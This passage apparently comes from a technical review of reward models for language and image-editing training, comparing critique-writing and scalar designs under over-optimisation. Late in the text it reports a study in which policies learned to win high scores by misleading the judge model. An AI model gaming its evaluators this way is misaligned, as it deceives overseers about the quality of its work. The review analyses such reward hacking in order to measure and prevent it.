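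Generating more critiques also has diminishing returns. Averaging over 32 critiques raised Critic-RM's accuracy on RewardBench from 89.6% to 90.5% in one version and from 90.5% to 91.0% in the other. For MM-RLHF, sampling several critiques lowered accuracy, which the researchers attribute to occasional inaccurate critiques.

A reward model could avoid most of the extra computation by writing only when its direct score is uncertain. If it wrote critiques for about a fifth of the images, the 86,400 tokens would shrink to about 17,300. JRM already predicts a spread for each score, which could serve as an imperfect trigger. The spread is also wide where annotators disagree about taste, and a critique won't settle whether people prefer a more orange sunset. Writing is most useful when the evidence is in the image but the network has failed to combine it.

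### What an overseer loses

When a score looks wrong, developers can read the written critique. Wu's survey lists explanations of the score and suggestions for improvement among the advantages of critiques. Developers can also check each claim in a critique separately. *EnGRICH* includes instructions for a language model to split a critique into single claims, each with the exact words that support it. The model doesn't see which response people preferred, so it can't change the critique to match their preference.

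*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that the critiques of CLoud and Critic-RM are mainly a by-product of the score and offer little that someone could act on. Yu, Chen and colleagues have evidence to the contrary. They gave critiques to a small Llama model that had to correct answers to reasoning problems. It was right about 74% of the time with Critic-RM's critiques, 70% with CLoud's, and 67% with those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the model from which Critic-RM was trained.

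With CLoud, a developer can delete a sentence from a critique, run the reward head again and see whether the score changes. JRM can also write a critique on request, but its developers can't test the score this way.

Even when a reward model writes a critique before scoring, the critique may not contain the real grounds for the score. In one example from Ankner and colleagues, the problem is to find the smallest number that is one less than twice its reciprocal. The correct answer is −2, and the rejected solution arrives at −1. CLoud's critique of that solution criticizes missing explanations, then describes −1 as the only valid answer. The reward head nevertheless gave the wrong solution a lower score, −0.0149 compared with 0.0027 for the correct one. This difference is equivalent to only a 50.4% chance of preferring the correct solution, so it may be luck. But the head also has access to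 the hidden states of the solution itself, and nothing in CLoud's loss requires the score to depend on the critique.

During a long training run, a reward model that writes before scoring also leaves a written critique for every score. If an image-editing model starts to get high scores for garish colours, the developers can search thousands of critiques for remarks about colour. With only scalar scores, they would first have to notice the problem in the images.

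### The comparison that is missing

JRM gains 5.9 points on EditReward-Bench and 4.1 on MMRB2 from training on critiques, although it doesn't write any when it scores. CLoud and Critic-RM, which write critiques before scoring, gain between 3.2 and 5.8 points on RewardBench in their own papers. The tasks, backbones and baselines all differ, so these results don't show that writing adds nothing. The main comparison for both CLoud and Critic-RM is with a scalar model that neither trained on critiques nor wrote any, which doesn't separate the effect of training on critiques from the effect of writing them.

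A single training run, with one backbone and one set of preference pairs and critiques, could separate the effect of learning to write critiques from the effect of writing one before scoring. Each training sequence would contain the images and the instruction, a scoring token, a critique, and a second scoring token, with a ranking loss at each scoring token. The first scoring token can't attend to the critique, so its score is what JRM would give, while the second token's score is what CLoud would give. Training without the critiques would provide a baseline for both.

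CLoud's results suggest that the late token should be trained on critiques the network wrote itself. At 300 tokens for each of JRM's 200,000 samples, the network would have to generate 60 million tokens, about as many as a reward model that writes its reasoning would generate during 700 updates of the image editor. A laboratory that already trains such editors has enough compute for this.

Researchers should also test the late token with the critique replaced by one written for a different edit. If the score barely changed, the head would be making almost no use of the text, and any advantage over the early token would have to come from the extra passes or from the late token's own training.

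The most informative test would use instructions of increasing length in which each step depends on the one before, such as the lists of cup swaps. If the early score matched the late one on simple requests but fell further behind with every added swap, the critiques would have improved how the backbone processes the picture without teaching it to carry out the steps. If the two scores stayed equal on lists longer than any in training, that would be the first direct evidence that the backbone performs the written reasoning internally.

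## Tests in which a policy is optimised against the score

A benchmark of preference pairs measures how often a reward model picks the better of two outputs collected in advance. Optimising a policy against the reward model's score favours the highest-scoring outputs, which may score well because they are good or because the reward model badly overrates them.

Suppose one in 300 of a policy's answers contains a turn of phrase that gets a very high score even though the answer is poor. About 0.7% of random pairs include such an answer, so the flaw can lower the reward model's benchmark accuracy by at most 0.7 points. If the reward model instead picks the best of ten answers, there is a 3% chance that it picks an overrated one. With 400 answers, the chance is 74%. Reinforcement learning makes this worse, because each high score makes the policy more likely to use the phrase again.

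If the reward model's errors are moderate and purely random, choosing from more answers still gives better ones on average, with diminishing returns. True quality falls when the reward model makes rare, large errors, and a benchmark with a few hundred pairs will contain hardly any of them.

### Choosing from hundreds of answers

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter verifier to pick the best of a growing number of solutions to mathematics problems. The share of problems solved rose up to 400 candidates per problem and then declined. They suggest that the search had begun to find wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. By default, these verifiers were also trained to generate solutions, so joint training didn't prevent over-optimisation. It may have delayed it, but they don't report the same test for a verifier trained only to judge solutions.

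Letting several of the top-ranked solutions vote on the final answer gave better results. With 100 candidates, three to five voters worked best, and with 3,200 candidates, about 30 did. Under voting, a wrong solution that fools the verifier is selected only if others reach the same wrong answer. This method can't be applied to JRM because edited photographs have no final answer to vote on.

Mathematics problems have known answers, so a decline in the policy's accuracy is easy to see. For chat responses, people would have to rate the outputs at every stage of optimisation. Gao and colleagues avoid this by replacing the people with a second reward model, called the gold model. The reward model under test, called the proxy, learns from the gold model's labels.

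### GRM and the gold score

Yang, Ding and colleagues used this design to test GRM, whose generation loss trains on preferred responses. Their gold model was a Mistral 7B reward model trained on the whole Unified-Feedback collection. They used it to label 20,000 pairs, then trained proxies based on Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B on those pairs. For each of 1,000 test prompts, Gemma 2B generated up to 405 responses, and each proxy selected one.

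They measure the strength of the selection by how far it moves the distribution of responses from the original policy's:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The KL divergence for best-of-n sampling is 0 for a single response, 4.0 for 150 responses and 5.0 for 405. Beyond 4, the gold scores of some ordinary reward models levelled off or fell while their proxy scores continued to rise. GRM's gold score kept rising. With the 7B proxies, it reached about 1.5 from a starting level of 0, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary reward model. If the gold scores are on the scale of the ranking loss, a gap of 1.0 corresponds to about a 73% chance, under the gold model, that GRM's choice is better than the ordinary model's.

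Reinforcement learning was a harder test. The researchers trained Gemma 2B for one epoch with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Gold scores soon began to fall for policies trained with the ordinary proxies, but with GRM they rose along with the proxy score. GPT-4o, an outside judge, compared the resulting policies on 100 prompts. It preferred the policy trained with GRM on 68 prompts and the one trained with the ordinary reward model on 27. With the larger proxies, the result was 73 to 21.

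Label smoothing did badly in these tests. With the Mistral proxies, its gold score dropped rapidly under both best-of-n selection and PPO. In one setting it had come close to GRM on RewardBench's reasoning pairs, so a developer who looked only at those pairs would have had little reason to prefer GRM.

In another experiment, the researchers flipped the preference labels of 25% of the training pairs. The ordinary proxies over-optimised more severely, while GRM's gold score peaked above 1.0 and didn't fall much afterwards. Random flips shouldn't change what a reward model learns from unlimited data. If annotators prefer an answer 90% of the time, the flips reduce this to

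$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70,$$

which still favours the same answer. The harm comes from memorising individual wrong labels, and a generation loss makes it harder for the network to devote itself to that. Human mistakes are less benign because they often have a common cause, such as a liking for long answers, and more data doesn't cancel them out. The experiment doesn't test robustness to errors of that kind.

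The main limitation of these results is the gold model, which is itself a reward model trained on the same collection that supplied the proxies' prompts and responses. The 7B proxies also started from the same family of language model as the gold model. If proxy and gold share an error, the policy can raise both scores by exploiting it. The GPT-4o comparison makes it unlikely that GRM's whole advantage comes from shared errors. The tests were also limited in scale, since the largest models had 7 billion weights and date from 2024, and the best-of-n test ended at about the number of candidates where performance with the 2021 verifiers had only begun to decline.

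Since GRM's training text contains no evaluations, a reward model can evidently become considerably harder to exploit without absorbing any reasoning about quality.

### JRM as the reward for an image editor

Yang and colleagues tested JRM by training the image editor OmniGen2 with Flow-GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method for models that turn noise into pictures. In each update, the editor made 12 edits for each of 24 requests, starting from different noise, and the reward model scored all 288. The program then compared each score with the average for its request.

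Before training, OmniGen2 scored 6.42 on GEdit-Bench and 3.44 on ImageEdit-Bench, another automatic benchmark for editors. The table shows how much it gained from training with each reward model, along with the reward model's accuracy on preference pairs.

| Reward model | Accuracy on EditReward-Bench (%) | Gain on GEdit-Bench | Gain on ImageEdit-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled critiques | 68.3 | +0.49 | +0.15 |
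| EditReward | 79.2 | +0.77 | +0.19 |
| Ranking only | 79.2 | +0.82 | +0.23 |
| Captions | 82.3 | +0.89 | +0.32 |
| JRM | 85.1 | +1.00 | +0.50 |

Every reward model improved the editor, including the one damaged by shuffled critiques. Training the reward model on preferences alone produced 82% of JRM's gain on GEdit-Bench, but only 46% on ImageEdit-Bench.

The three runs of reinforcement learning with JRM, which differed only in the editor's training, gave average gains of 0.95 ± 0.06 on GEdit-Bench and 0.48 ± 0.04 on ImageEdit-Bench. Yang and colleagues report no repeats for the ranking-only model. If its runs vary as much as JRM's, JRM's average lead of 0.13 on GEdit-Bench is slightly less than two standard errors, and its lead of 0.25 on ImageEdit-Bench is more than five. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the variation, so the GEdit-Bench lead could be due to chance, but the ImageEdit-Bench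 lead is probably real. By the same calculation, the caption model can't be distinguished from JRM on GEdit-Bench but is clearly behind on ImageEdit-Bench. Critiques therefore seem to add something that captions don't, at least according to ImageEdit-Bench's judge.

The backbone makes some difference too. Training against the JRM version built on the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B produced gains of 0.92 and 0.37, still larger than those from EditReward on the same backbone. A stronger editor gained only 0.12 and 0.08 from training against JRM. An editor that already makes few obvious mistakes has less room to improve, and the remaining differences between its edits may be too fine for the reward model to rank reliably.

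### Who judges the editor

Both benchmarks use models rather than people as judges, and Yang and colleagues don't name the models. GEdit-Bench's measure, VIEScore, works with various general-purpose models. *EditScore* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 to judge editors on GEdit-Bench. If JRM's tests followed that practice, OpenAI's models both wrote the critiques and judged the results. JRM may then have learned to penalise the faults that OpenAI's models detect, and the editor may have learned to avoid those faults in particular.

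In *EditScore*, Luo and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 score the same training edits, trained one reward model on each set of scores, and used each reward model to train a copy of OmniGen2. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 then each rated both trained copies.

| Source of the training scores | Rating by GPT-4.1 | Rating by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 6.375 | 5.834 |
| GPT-5 | 6.292 | 5.768 |

GPT-5 rated the editor trained on GPT-4.1's scores slightly higher than the editor trained on GPT-5's scores, so there is no evidence that its ratings favour the editor trained on its own scores. However, the differences are no larger than expected between repeated runs, and this comparison can't detect preferences that the two judges share.

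These judges also agree with people less often than JRM does. On EditReward-Bench, GPT-4.1 ranks 70.5% of the pairs correctly, fewer than GPT-5. Averaging over hundreds of edits removes much of the judges' random error, but any consistent bias, such as a preference for saturated colours, would remain. Yang and colleagues show examples of the edited pictures side by side, but they report no human ratings of the trained editor's output. The most useful addition would be a few hundred blind comparisons by people between the editor trained with JRM and the one trained with the ranking-only model.

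### Rows from another laboratory

The JRM paper also lists two results from *EditScore*. Training against GPT-4.1's scores gained 0.45 and 0.26, and training against the 8-billion-weight EditScore model gained 0.61 and 0.22. EditScore is a generative reward model that writes its reasons before each score and averages four scores per edit. Comparing these gains with JRM's does not establish that JRM's single pass is better than four written evaluations.

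The two laboratories report the same main Flow-GRPO settings, but their GEdit-Bench scores for the untrained OmniGen2 differ, at 6.28 and 6.42. The choice of judge can also shift results, as in the table above, where replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 lowers the same editor's rating by 0.54. The training algorithm matters about as much. With the 7-billion-weight model from Luo and colleagues, the editor reached 6.68 under Flow-GRPO and 7.21 under a refined version, TempFlow-GRPO.

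The reward models also learned from different sources, EditScore from GPT-4.1's scores and JRM from human preferences. Even the ranking-only model, which has no critiques to absorb, gained 0.21 more on GEdit-Bench than EditScore did. So something other than joint training must account for much of the distance between the two papers. (The first version of the JRM paper also gives the EditScore-trained editor 6.89 for visual quality, where *EditScore* reports 7.77. The lower figure matches the overall score and looks like a copying error.)

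In their set-up, Luo and colleagues found that the editor learned faster and ended up better when they averaged four written evaluations instead of using one. A single evaluation sometimes gave an unstable score. A reward head has a practical advantage here because it returns the same score every time it processes the same edit.

### Whether the training ran long enough

Yang and colleagues report that JRM's reward and the independent GEdit-Bench score rose together during training. This suggests that the editor improved, but because the score was still rising, the result doesn't show how much optimisation JRM can withstand. To measure that, researchers would have to keep training until the GEdit-Bench score stalls or falls, and do the same with the ranking-only model.

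The ranking of reward models by gain also suggests that optimisation was mild. In the table of reward models, gains closely track accuracy on ordinary pairs, as expected if the editor still makes ordinary edits. If training had pushed the editor towards unusual pictures that exploit a particular reward model, the ranking could easily have changed. JRM's better accuracy is therefore enough to explain its larger gains, without assuming that it also resists over-optimisation better.

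Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a much longer test on chat responses in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, which shows that the important changes can come late in optimisation. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, as the gold judge. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict its scores from 0 to 9, either directly or after written reasoning, and then optimised three language models against these judges for up to 1,200 steps.

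Direct and reasoning judges performed similarly on a fixed test set. A direct judge with 14 billion weights reached an agreement of 87.8 with the gold judge, where 100 is perfect, and a reasoning judge with 4 billion weights reached 85.9. Yet every policy trained against a direct judge eventually over-optimised. Larger direct judges only delayed the fall in the gold score, and a penalty for moving away from the starting policy didn't prevent it. For policies trained against the 4- and 8-billion-weight reasoning judges, the gold score rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then rapidly to a very high level.

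Liu and colleagues read the outputs of one such policy and found that it had learned to get high scores by misleading the judge rather than by answering the requests well. The same outputs also misled GPT-4.1 on a public benchmark, where the policy's creative writing beat that of a much stronger model about 90% of the time.

The reasoning judges may therefore have shared the gold judge's weaknesses rather than being free of weaknesses. They had learned from its written reasoning as well as its scores. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges on the scores alone, the policies over-optimised as usual. So writing out reasoning before scoring wasn't enough to prevent this, and an output that exploits a flaw in one judge's reasoning may well exploit the same flaw in a judge that closely copies it. The same concern applies to JRM if an OpenAI model judged its editor, since JRM's critiques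 come from GPT-5.

Judges that reasoned at greater length had higher agreement and generally led to policies with higher gold scores. Those that wrote about 43, 200 and 980 tokens reached agreements of 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3, respectively. Giving the 14-billion-weight direct judge a written list of criteria for each request raised its agreement to 89.7, above that of the best reasoning judge, but policies still over-optimised against it.

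These results may not extend to every reward model that scores without generating text. The direct judges in these experiments learned only to output a score. They had no reward head, no ranking loss and no critiques to predict, so the results leave open whether joint training would have made them harder to exploit.

### A test of scalar, joint and writing reward models

To settle that question, researchers could combine the design of Liu and colleagues with JRM's existing controls. A gold judge would label one set of preference pairs and write a critique of every output. The researchers would then train four reward models from the same backbone. The first would learn only to rank, the second would also learn to generate plain descriptions of the outputs, and the third would learn to rank and to generate the critiques. The fourth would learn from the same critiques and pairs, but would write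 a critique before scoring. The researchers would then optimise the same policy against each of the four, with three repeats.

Every run should continue well past the point where the ranking-only model's gold score begins to fall. At regular intervals, people should compare the policy's outputs with those of the original policy, without knowing which is which. These ratings are essential because a gold judge that supplied the critiques can share the reward models' errors. A judge from another developer would be a cheaper check between human ratings, but the GPT-4.1 result shows that it can't replace them.

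If the joint model learns in training what writing a critique would contribute, then human ratings should stay high for about as long when a policy is optimised against it as when one is optimised against the model that writes critiques, and for longer than with the model trained on descriptions. If training on text only preserves the backbone's existing features, descriptions should work as well as critiques. If the extra computation used in writing is the reason a reward model is hard to exploit, the joint model should fail at about the same point as the ranking-only model, however accurate it is on fixed pairs.

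A large laboratory could afford these runs. Liu and colleagues used 32 A100 GPUs for about 120 hours to train a policy, and another 32 GPUs to run a reasoning judge. At that rate, nine runs with the reward models that don't write and three with the one that does would take roughly 58,000 GPU-hours, assuming that scoring without writing adds little compute. The three runs with the writing model would use 40% of those hours.
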